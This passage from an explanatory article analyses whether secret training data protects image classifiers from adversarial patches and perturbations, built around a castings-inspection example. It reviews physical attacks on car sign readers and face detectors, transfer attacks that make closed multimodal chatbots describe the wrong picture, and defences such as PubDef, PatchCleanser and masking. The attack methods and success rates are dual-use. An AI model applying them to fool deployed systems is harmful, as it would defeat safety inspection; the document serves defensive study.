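The left side is the true chance of at least one success in $n$ tries on a randomly chosen picture, and the right side is the simple calculation's result. Suppose half the pictures are immune and the other half have a 14.2% chance per try. The average chance per try is still 7.1%, but 30 tries succeed only about 49% of the time, because attacks on the immune half always fail. Mao and colleagues found some evidence of such variation, as pictures that a surrogate mislabelled before any attack were better starting points for fooling the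 services.

Tries also cost more in the physical world. At one sticker a month, 30 tries would take the supplier two and a half years. Each failure also leaves evidence behind. Suppose every failed sticker has a 5% chance of exposing the supplier. Even if he could go on indefinitely, the chance that he succeeds before the company catches him is

$$\frac{0.071}{0.071+0.929\times 0.05}\approx 0.60$$

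That is well short of the 90% he needed in the earlier example.

### Road signs on a car park roof

Carmakers sell systems that read road signs through a windscreen camera and show them on the dashboard. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, tested four 2023 or 2024 car models from popular brands. The researchers stuck printed patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, trying to keep the cars from detecting them. They chose three attacks that earlier research had shown to transfer between neural networks in the physical world, and computed each on two public detection networks. These networks were trained on a public collection of everyday photographs for the stop sign attacks and on a collection of American road signs for the speed limit attacks.

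Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, giving five functions to attack and 30 combinations to test. The researchers drove each combination three times. Only two combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

In both successes, the same car failed to detect the stop sign on all three runs. One used an attack whose original paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its original paper had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

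These results show that treating tries as independent can be misleading. Six of the 90 runs succeeded. If the successes had been spread at random, the chance of them forming two complete sets of three would have been about one in 1.4 million. A driver who repeated a failed attack on the same car would probably have kept failing. Changing the attack could help, but someone who made all six patterns for each sign would still have beaten only one of the five functions.

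Even this small number of runs took more than two hours per car, because someone had to drive past the sign, circle back and change the patterns by hand. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that 30 runs per pattern would take at least ten hours, by which time the daylight would have changed. An attacker on a public road would have the same problem and would also be in view of other people.

The researchers' main explanation for the failures is that the cars remember signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could notice it, whereas an attack that makes a fake sign appear has to work only once. If $f_j$ is the chance of fooling the detector at moment $j$, and there are $m$ independent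 moments, then

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

With five moments and a 50% chance at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to public detectors. The three hiding attacks worked on an average of 39.1% of video frames when transferred to six other networks. After allowing for memory, the estimated success rate was 12.6%. When they attacked the networks the patterns were designed for, with full access to the weights, the success rates of two of the three attacks dropped to 6.6% and 5.2%. A system built on a public network with no secret data could therefore be about as hard to attack as the commercial cars were.

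Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, while the only car fooled by any attack did remember them. The products must also differ in some other way, such as the detector, the camera or how the software processes images.

The slow test speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, taking about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph, it would take about four. If the car had one chance a second to detect the sign, an attack that hid it 90% of the time at each chance would hide it for the whole approach about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% at 30 mph.

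The carmakers' training photographs are probably among the less important secrets here, since the signs are public. The castings company may gain more from the lesson about memory. If it photographs each part from several angles and rejects any part that looks cracked in any picture, the supplier's sticker has to work in all of them.

Faces are also easy for outsiders to photograph, and printed attacks on commercial face detection have been more successful. In *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a group of public face detectors to compute patches, which 17 volunteers wore on their cheeks. The researchers had no details of the commercial products' training data or models, but they report that the patches stopped several apps from detecting the wearers' faces, on four smartphones, a laptop and a surveillance camera. Covering part of the face may make detection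 harder whatever the patch shows, but the results show that secret training data did not protect these systems.

### Models that describe pictures

The newest evidence comes from multimodal large language models, chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. They usually contain an image encoder, which passes features of the picture to the language model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights private and do not publish the full training data. In recent studies, attackers using only public encoders as surrogates made faint changes to a photograph that caused such a model to describe a different photograph.

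*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) tested eleven closed models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs per model and letting each pixel value change by at most 16 out of 255. The table shows the percentage of attacks that made the model describe the chosen subject, both for this attack and for an earlier one from *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (March 2026).

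| Closed model | March attack | October attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

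The October attack averaged 66.7% on the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which the researchers tested in August 2026, and 75.0% on the other six.

The newer attack was about twice as successful as the older one against the GPT-5.6 models. As in the laboratory studies, a better attack removed much of the apparent protection even though the training data stayed secret.

The October attack averaged 86.3% on six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That is 11 to 20 points higher than on the commercial systems, but the difference doesn't show that secret training data protected them, because developers who release weights often keep the training images private. One of the surrogates also came from the same family as two of the open-weight targets, which may have made those targets easier to attack.

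*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) also reports widely overlapping attack success rates for closed and open models. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash and 44.5% on GPT-5.4, all closed. On open-weight models, its success rate ranged from 87.1% on GLM-4.6V to 28.0% on Gemma 3 27B, the lowest among all these models.

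The number of surrogates made a much larger difference. Yuan and colleagues normally used three public encoders together as surrogates. When they used only one, success dropped to 6% on GPT-5.4, 14% on the Gemini model and 23% on the Claude model, even though the targets' data were equally secret in both tests. Turning on the models' extended reasoning changed the results by less than three points.

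Newer models are not reliably harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (May 2026) reports a higher attack success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on Claude 4.6 (69.2%). *On Success and Simplicity* (July 2026) found the opposite trend at OpenAI, where small GPT-5 models were more robust than small GPT-4.1 models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its full training data, so secrecy cannot explain the differences between generations.

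### How far describing resembles classifying

In the studies by Jia and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, the attacked model wrote short descriptions of the altered photograph and the photograph the attacker wanted it to see. A second model, GPT-4o, scored how similar the descriptions were, and a score of at least about 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. This resembles a targeted attack on a classifier in that the model has to name a particular wrong subject. That rarely happens by accident, and four older attacks succeeded no more than 1% of the time on any of the closed models that Yuan and colleagues tested.

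The resemblance is weaker for the distinction the castings company needs. "A metal part on a conveyor belt" would describe a cracked casting and a sound one equally well, so a judge could count the attack as a success even if the model could still detect the crack. A classifier has to label the casting either cracked or sound. The attacker also computed a separate change for each photograph and edited the file, so the supplier could not use these attacks.

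*On Success and Simplicity* used a task closer to classification, asking models whether a picture and a piece of text matched. But its attacks altered both the picture and the text, so its results do not measure the effect of altering the picture alone.

The rules for judging success can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of model does. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* reports a 3.5% success rate for an older method, M-Attack, on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Jia and colleagues report 57% for the same method on the same model. The test pictures, surrogates or scoring rules presumably differed. The gap between these two results is several times larger than the gap between open and closed models.

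### Why attacks on products fail

When an attack works in a laboratory but fails on a commercial product, the product usually differs from the laboratory system in several ways. The table lists the main differences other than the training data.

| Study | Architecture | Preprocessing | Labels | Camera | Memory over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Many more than the surrogate's for objects, matched by hand | None, files uploaded | None, single pictures |
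| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Public road signs | Printed patterns, car cameras, daylight | Yes, in three of four cars |
| Ma and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | Face or no face | Printed patches, device cameras | Unknown |
| Studies of multimodal models | Mostly unknown for closed models | Unknown for closed models | Free descriptions, or whether text matches | None, files uploaded | None, single pictures |

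Any of these could produce a drop that looks like the effect of secret data. Preprocessing is one example, since services often resize or compress pictures before passing them to a model. In a test with 100 pairs of photographs, Jia and colleagues passed their altered photographs through a median filter, a very simple operation that replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours. The attack's average success rate on six closed models fell from 85.5% to 60.5%, a larger drop than the difference they found between open and closed models.

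The castings company could easily misread its own results for this reason. If outside testers attacked its classifier and failed, the manager might credit the secrecy of the photographs. But if the attacks failed because of how the software shrinks each picture, a routine camera update could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

The attacks on the car that missed the stop sign and the chatbots that described the wrong picture worked even though the training data was private, so secrecy is not enough to protect every product. The failed attacks do not show that secrecy protected the other products, because no study attacked the same product with and without access to its training data. The controlled tests of mismatched data came closer to isolating the effect of secrecy, but they used networks that researchers had built themselves.

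No commercial result so far can therefore be attributed to data secrecy alone, and only a product's owner can run the test that would settle the matter. The castings company could give one team its 12,000 photographs and another team only pictures that a supplier could take, while hiding the weights from both. Both teams would train the same kind of surrogates, print stickers of the same size and have the same number of tries on the same inspection line. If the team with the company's photographs got many more cracked castings through, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much secrecy protects against that attack.

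## Secrecy compared with other defences

Suppose the castings company runs that test, and the team with its 12,000 photographs gets twice as many cracked castings through as the other team. Keeping the photographs secret would then give some protection. But the company would still have to consider how long the secret will last, and whether a defence that works even against someone who has seen the photographs would protect it better.

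### How training data gets out

If the classifier runs inside the cameras, its weights are what is most likely to leak. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) warns that attackers can recover the weights of a model that a developer gives to users, and cites a case study of Google's filter for phishing pages.

The weights hold traces of the training pictures. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the activations that those pictures produced. Someone with the weights can read these figures and generate pictures that produce similar ones. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Vardi and colleagues recovered recognisable training pictures from the weights of small networks trained on a few hundred examples to distinguish two categories. Doing the same for a large network trained on 12,000 photographs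 is much harder.

The supplier would have little use for reconstructed pictures while he has the weights, but they might help him later. If the company discovered the theft, retrained its classifier on the same photographs and moved it to a server, he could train a surrogate for the new version on whatever pictures he had recovered.

Some image classifiers are trained on public data, which leaves little to keep secret. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of 39,270 photographs of German road signs in 43 categories. An attacker can download these photographs instead of taking new ones.

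Researchers who design defences often assume a partial leak. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) computed patches using 20% of a model's training pictures, because getting the whole set is often unfeasible. In *Jujutsu*, Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) assume that the attacker has other pictures from the same distribution, because earlier universal attacks often needed nothing more.

Some outsiders may also have a right to see the data. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must document where their training data came from and how they selected and labelled it. Regulators can demand the datasets themselves if they need them for their checks. They must protect trade secrets, so the data does not become public, but more people handle the files.

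### What secrecy costs the model's users

Suppose the castings company sells its classifier to another foundry, without the photographs. The foundry learns about printed patches and wants to make the classifier harder to fool. The usual method, adversarial training, needs labelled photographs, which the foundry doesn't have.

Adversarial training works poorly when it uses different images from the network's original training data. In *Data Free Shield*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024) took networks trained on one medical image collection and adversarially trained them on another, or on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. With few exceptions, these networks gained little resistance compared with those adversarially trained on their own data.

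Their method, DataFreeShield, gets substitute pictures out of the network. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels to lower a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{class}} + \alpha_2 L_{\text{feature}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{prior}}, \qquad \alpha_i \sim U(0,1)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is small when the network confidently assigns the picture to a chosen category. $L_{\text{feature}}$ is small when the activations match the means and variances stored in the batch normalisation layers. $L_{\text{prior}}$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Earlier methods kept the weights $\alpha_i$ fixed, which made the pictures too similar. DataFreeShield draws new weights at random for every batch, so different batches emphasise different terms.

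The program then starts a copy $S$ of the original network $T$ and trains it on the artificial pictures $\hat x$ and perturbed versions of them, $\hat x'$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(S(\hat x),T(\hat x)\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(\hat x'),T(\hat x)\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(\hat x'),S(\hat x)\big)$$

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy's answers close to the original's, the second encourages the same answers on perturbed pictures, and the third penalises answers that change quickly as the picture changes. The formula doesn't use the artificial pictures' labels because they may be wrong. As a further precaution, the program changes a weight only when at least three quarters of the batches would move it in the same direction.

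The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "under attack" figures show accuracy against a standard set of strong attacks. The attacker had the model's weights and could change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255 on the first three datasets and up to 8 on the medical ones.

| Dataset | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Best adapted rival under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 94.1 | 62.7 | 33.1 |
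| CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| Organ scans | 83.4 | 42.6 | 24.5 |
| Blood cells | 59.9 | 19.3 | 9.7 |
| Pathology slides | 33.1 | 25.4 | 3.9 |

The researchers adapted the competing defences from methods for other problems, so large gains over them are less impressive than they look. The bottom row is the most worrying for anyone with unusual private data. The hardened network labelled only a third of unaltered pathology slides correctly, while the same type of network labelled 91% correctly with a defence that leaves the network unchanged.

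By contrast, an attacker with the weights of a convolutional network can usually do without the training pictures and lose only a few percentage points. Two of the adapted rivals, DaST and data-free model extraction, were originally ways to copy other people's models. So once the weights are out, withholding the photographs may hinder the foundry more than the supplier. The foundry should ask the castings company, which still has the photographs and can use them, to harden the classifier before selling it.

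### Hardening that assumes nothing is secret

Adversarial training seeks weights $\theta$ that do well even on the worst small change to each picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current classifier, so the developer has to compute new perturbations throughout training. The formula does not depend on the attacker's ignorance. However, adversarial training does not prove that the classifier is robust, because the developer can only search for the worst change and may not find it. It can also backfire when the attacker's surrogate learned different categories or the attacked images come from a different source.

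Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate. When Sitawarin and colleagues compared ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, the best adversarially trained one labelled 63.0% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 80.4% for an ordinary one. A factory would turn the defence off if it made the classifier reject sound castings at close to that error rate.

Hardening against patches takes longer still, because the developer needs many different patches. Lee, Na and colleagues took 49 hours on one graphics card to compute a single patch against YOLOv5, a program that finds objects in pictures. A method called IPG computes each patch on a small random sample of the pictures, starting from the previous patch. It produced 25 patches in 113 hours, or about four and a half hours each. These patches were slightly weaker, hiding objects at a rate of 60.0% compared with 66.9%, but a varied set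 is more useful for training than one stronger patch.

Instead of keeping its training data secret, a company could choose an architecture different from those attackers are likely to use. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, pasted ten existing patches, computed on three older convolutional networks, into pictures for ten ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9%, while that of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%. None of the patches had been computed on a transformer, so a company that relied on this result would be assuming that the attacker did not know or guess which architecture it used.

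### PubDef and the attacker who cannot train

Sitawarin and colleagues think the usual assumption of an all-knowing attacker makes defence needlessly burdensome. They instead assume an attacker who downloads public models for the same task, computes perturbations on them and hopes these also fool the target. This attacker doesn't have the target's weights or training set, and cannot train a network or query the target repeatedly. Their defence, PubDef, therefore relies on secret data as well as secret weights, and is the closest this research comes to a defence built on a confidential training set.

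The training resembles adversarial training, except that the perturbations come from the public models:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x_{\text{adv},i}$ is the picture altered by attack $i$ on one public model, and $\pi_i$ is the weight given to that attack. Because the public models do not change, the developer can compute all the perturbations beforehand. The researchers estimate that 50 rounds of training take about half as long with PubDef as with adversarial training.

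They used only three or four public models, chosen to cover ordinary training, adversarial training under two limits, and training against blur and other everyday damage. They then attacked the resulting classifier with 11 methods, each computed on 24 public models, and counted only the most successful of the 264 combinations.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, worst attack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, worst attack |
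|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef did better than adversarial training on both counts, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, attacks left out of PubDef's training lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points more than attacks included in it, but on ImageNet the difference was 7.6 points. The researchers suspect that attacks computed on public models are more alike than people had assumed.

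Keeping training data secret gives no protection if the model's weights leak, because ordinary projected gradient descent then reduces accuracy to 0%. With 1,000 queries per picture, an attacker cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.1% to 8.8%. Adding random noise to every incoming picture raised accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 88.9%.

PubDef would protect the castings company less than these figures suggest. The supplier can photograph castings and train his own surrogate model, and Sitawarin and colleagues admit that this might get around the defence. There may be no public model that inspects castings, in which case the company would have little to train against. PubDef also covers only faint changes to the whole picture, whereas the supplier uses a sticker.

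### Secrets that a developer can replace

The castings company's photographs make a poor secret key, partly because the company cannot easily change them. Some defences instead use a secret that a developer can discard.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, scramble pictures before classifying them. A secret key determines how the software rearranges or changes the pixels within each small block. The developer trains the classifier on scrambled pictures, and the camera scrambles every new picture in the same way. The attacker may know the training photographs and the method, but not the key. If the key leaks, the developer can choose another and retrain on the same photographs. If the camera holds both the weights and the key, someone who takes it apart can extract both, so this defence suits a server better. It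 also comes with no proof that an attacker needs the key to fool the classifier.

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) assumes that thieves will eventually steal the model. Its system, Neo, trains each version of the classifier with a different set of hidden data, which slightly shifts the boundaries between categories. After a theft, the owner switches to a new version and adds a filter. The filter looks for inputs that fit the stolen version too closely, as attacks computed on that version do. In tests, the protection lasted through 7 to 10 successive thefts, or slightly fewer if the attacker adapted to Neo. Part of the training data acts as a key here, which works because the owner can generate more of it whenever needed. The castings company cannot do this with photographs of real castings.

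Jujutsu requires even less secrecy. The attacker has the network's weights but has not seen a small set of held-back pictures, which the defender can replace at any time. Jujutsu finds the region of an incoming picture that most influences the classifier's answer and copies that region into an unimportant corner of a held-back picture. If the classifier then gives both pictures the same label, the region is probably an adversarial patch, because a universal patch determines the label of any picture it is placed in, while a piece of an ordinary object does not.

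With a thousand categories, two pictures seldom get the same label by chance. The castings company has only four categories, so chance matches would be more common, and it would have to copy suspicious regions from "sound" castings into pictures of cracked ones. It should also leave out Jujutsu's second stage, in which another network removes the suspected patch and paints in what was probably behind it. On a casting, that network might well paint smooth metal in place of a crack.

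Other detectors learn what patches look like. Kumar and Agarwal trained classifiers to separate pictures with patches from pictures without. When the test used the same patch as the training, the detectors based on VGG-16 classified 97% to 100% of pictures correctly on one of the two datasets. VGG-16 did best on familiar patches, but a transformer did best on unfamiliar ones, so a developer who chose a detector by its results on familiar patches could easily choose the wrong one. This kind of detector doesn't depend on secrecy, but it does depend on the attacker not inventing a new style of patch.

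### Covering every part of the picture

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated size can change the prediction on a given picture, even if the attacker has the weights, the training data and the defence's code. For patch attacks, most such proofs rely on the fact that covering a patch removes its effect.

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, slid a grey square across each picture and recorded the classifier's label at every position. Wherever an adversarial patch is, the square covers it completely at some positions, and the true label should reappear there. If two labels each fill a whole cluster of neighbouring positions, the program raises an alarm. This method detects an attack but does not identify the correct label.

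Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, recover the label as well, by covering the picture twice. The defence works as follows.

1. The developer decides on the largest patch to defend against and prepares $k$ masks, black squares at fixed positions, such that at least one mask completely hides any patch of that size. On a picture 224 pixels wide, with a patch 32 pixels wide (2% of the area) and six masks in each direction, each mask has to be 64 pixels wide. The masks start 33 pixels apart or less, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside the next. This gives 36 masks.

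2. The program applies each mask in turn and collects $k$ one-mask predictions. If they all agree, it returns that label and stops. This is what usually happens when there is no patch.

3. If they disagree, the program takes the most common label as the majority and looks at each mask that led to a different label. It keeps that mask in place and adds every other mask in turn.

4. If the label stays the same whichever second mask it adds, the program returns that label. If the label changes, it discards that mask and tries the next one.

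5. If no dissenting label survives, the program returns the majority label.

A set of $k$ masks has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of different masks, or 630 for 36 masks, so the program needs at most 666 different predictions for one picture.

The developer can certify a test picture $x$ with true label $y$ if the classifier $F$ gives the right answer under every pair of masks, counting a mask paired with itself as a single mask:

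$$F(x\odot m_i\odot m_j)=y\qquad\text{for all } i,j\in\{1,\dots,k\}$$

To prove this, suppose the condition holds for the clean picture and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask $m^*$ hides the patch, so the prediction under $m^*$ is correct. If all the one-mask predictions agree, they must agree on the right label. If some other mask leads to a wrong label, adding $m^*$ hides the patch and gives the right label, so the program rejects the wrong label in step 4. If the majority label is wrong, the prediction under $m^*$ differs from it. That prediction stays correct under every second mask, so the program returns the right label before it reaches step 5.

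The argument does not depend on what the patch shows or how the attacker made it, so publishing the training data does not weaken the defence. The table gives the results on ImageNet for a vision transformer that labelled 84.8% of pictures correctly when undefended.

| Patch, as a share of the picture | Accuracy on unaltered pictures, % | Certified accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1 | 66.4 |
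| 2% | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| 3% | 83.8 | 59.0 |
| About 8% | Above 80 | 46.1 |
| 25% | Above 80 | 20.5 |

Before PatchCleanser, the best certified accuracy for a 2% patch was 26.0%. The data-free patches of Zhou and colleagues covered 10% of the picture, so they would fall between the last two rows of the table. PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks. A faster setting with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures against a 2% patch.

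The guarantee holds only for patches that fit the developer's assumption, so a guarantee against one sticker doesn't cover an attack with two. Xiang and colleagues can extend the masks to cover two patches of 1% each, but on a sample of 500 pictures this lowers certified accuracy from 63.2%, for one patch of 2%, to 45.8%. The check also needs the true label, so certified accuracy measures performance on test pictures and doesn't guarantee the result for a new picture from the camera. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this by certifying pictures after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

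### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Running hundreds of predictions per picture is slow, so in *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try using only one round of masks. They arrange the masks so that exactly $c$ of them cover each possible patch position. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly $c$ times, the program returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's, with accuracy on unaltered pictures almost the same as without a defence.

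The voting rule, as described, seems to have a gap. Suppose there are 36 masks, 4 of which hide the whole patch and produce the label "cracked". A fifth mask hides only half of the patch, but this also produces "cracked". The other 31 predictions are "sound". No label appears exactly four times, so the program returns "sound". Unless the certification check rules out such cases, the figures are not comparable with PatchCleanser's and should be tested independently before anyone relies on them.

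*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies only that the right label stays among a model's top few answers, which is a weaker guarantee. Its method still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of pictures when the patch was 96 pixels wide. This guarantee may be good enough for a search engine, but it is no use to a factory with four labels, because the top few answers would include most or all of them.

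The traffic sign results of Saxena and colleagues are the most instructive for industrial use. PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained classifier certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of signs, because a single mask can hide the digits on a speed limit sign and make 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In one network, masks over the centre raised the error rate from about 3% to between 50% and 59%. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on the centre. For a patch covering 2.4% of the picture, a ResNet-50's certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%. Its accuracy on unaltered signs, with the defence running, fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. They trained each network once and tested on 2,000 pictures with digital patches, so the exact figures may change.

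Cracks pose the same problem, but here training cannot fix it. If a mask covers the whole crack, the image looks like one of a sound casting, and no classifier can tell that the casting is cracked. PatchCleanser would therefore certify few castings with small cracks.

But the company only needs to stop cracked castings, not label them correctly. It could adapt McCoyd and colleagues' idea and accept a casting only if the classifier labels it "sound" under all 36 single masks. When the supplier puts a sticker on a cracked casting, at least one mask hides the sticker. If the crack is still visible under that mask and the classifier recognises it, the casting fails inspection whatever the sticker shows. The company can check beforehand, on its own photographs of cracked castings, whether the classifier recognises cracks that remain visible under the masks. The rule fails only if the mask hides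 the crack too, which mostly happens when the sticker is on or beside the crack.

This rule takes 36 predictions per casting and no second round, but it raises more false alarms. If each masked picture of a sound casting has a 0.1% chance of getting another label, the rule rejects at most 3.6% of sound castings, and a person can inspect those. Xiang and colleagues object to defences that only raise an alarm because an attacker can trigger alarms at will, which is dangerous in a driverless car. That objection matters less here because a supplier of cracked castings wants to avoid alarms. However, the rule is untested and would need a classifier trained on masked pictures.

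### What official guidance asks for

Official documents recommend both confidentiality and testing, and do not present either as a substitute for the other. In NIST's terminology report, Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against altered inputs that have held up so far. Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of a picture, and formal verification uses mathematics to prove properties of a network. None of the three requires the developer to hide the training data.

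The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, called ATLAS, which includes secrecy among its countermeasures. MITRE advises organisations to limit what they publish about the data, architectures and weights behind their products. The catalogue lists model hardening and query restrictions separately.

Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should protect training data from unauthorised access and, separately, test models for security before release. They should also check that a model's outputs do not let users work out non-public facts about the model or its training data. The earlier NCSC advice to protect information about a model is consistent with this.

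The EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make a model err. A developer could hardly meet that requirement by citing the secrecy of its training data. Quality control of castings is probably not a high-risk use under the Act, but a customer who builds the castings into safety equipment might still ask for evidence of such resilience.

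Much of this confidentiality has nothing to do with adversarial attacks. A hospital has to keep patients' scans private even if publishing them would not help an attacker. The castings company may want to hide its defect rates from competitors. These reasons justify the expense of securing the files, but it is misleading for a manager to list that security under "robustness" and cut the budget for testing.

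### The defences side by side

| Defence | What must stay secret | What it guarantees | What it costs | What remains if the secret leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training data | The photographs, and ideally their source | Nothing | Little for the developer; customers cannot easily harden the model | An undefended classifier |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | Nothing proven | Long training; accuracy of 63.0% instead of 80.4% on ImageNet | No secret to leak |
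| PubDef | The weights and training data | Nothing proven | About 2 points of accuracy on ImageNet | With the weights, 0% accuracy under attack |
| Keyed scrambling | The key | Nothing proven | Training on scrambled pictures | Nothing until the developer changes the key and retrains |
| Neo | The current version and its hidden data | Nothing proven; 7 to 10 recoveries in tests | A new version after each theft, and a filter | Protection returns with the next version |
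| Jujutsu | A few held-back pictures | Nothing proven | Extra computation for each picture | The defender draws new pictures |
| PatchCleanser | Nothing | The right label on certified pictures, for patches up to a set size | Up to 666 predictions per picture with 36 masks | No secret to leak |

Keeping training data secret is probably the cheapest defence in the table for a developer, who can combine it with any of the others unless regulators, customers or auditors need to see the data.

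Testing the classifier as if the data had leaked means giving the testers all 12,000 photographs, the name of the backbone and, if the cameras contain the weights, a camera. If their stickers get 40% of cracked castings through and the company can't accept that rate, it should add masking or a second camera angle until the rate is low enough. It should wait until then to repeat the test with people who have seen none of the photographs, and should count any further drop as an extra benefit of secrecy.
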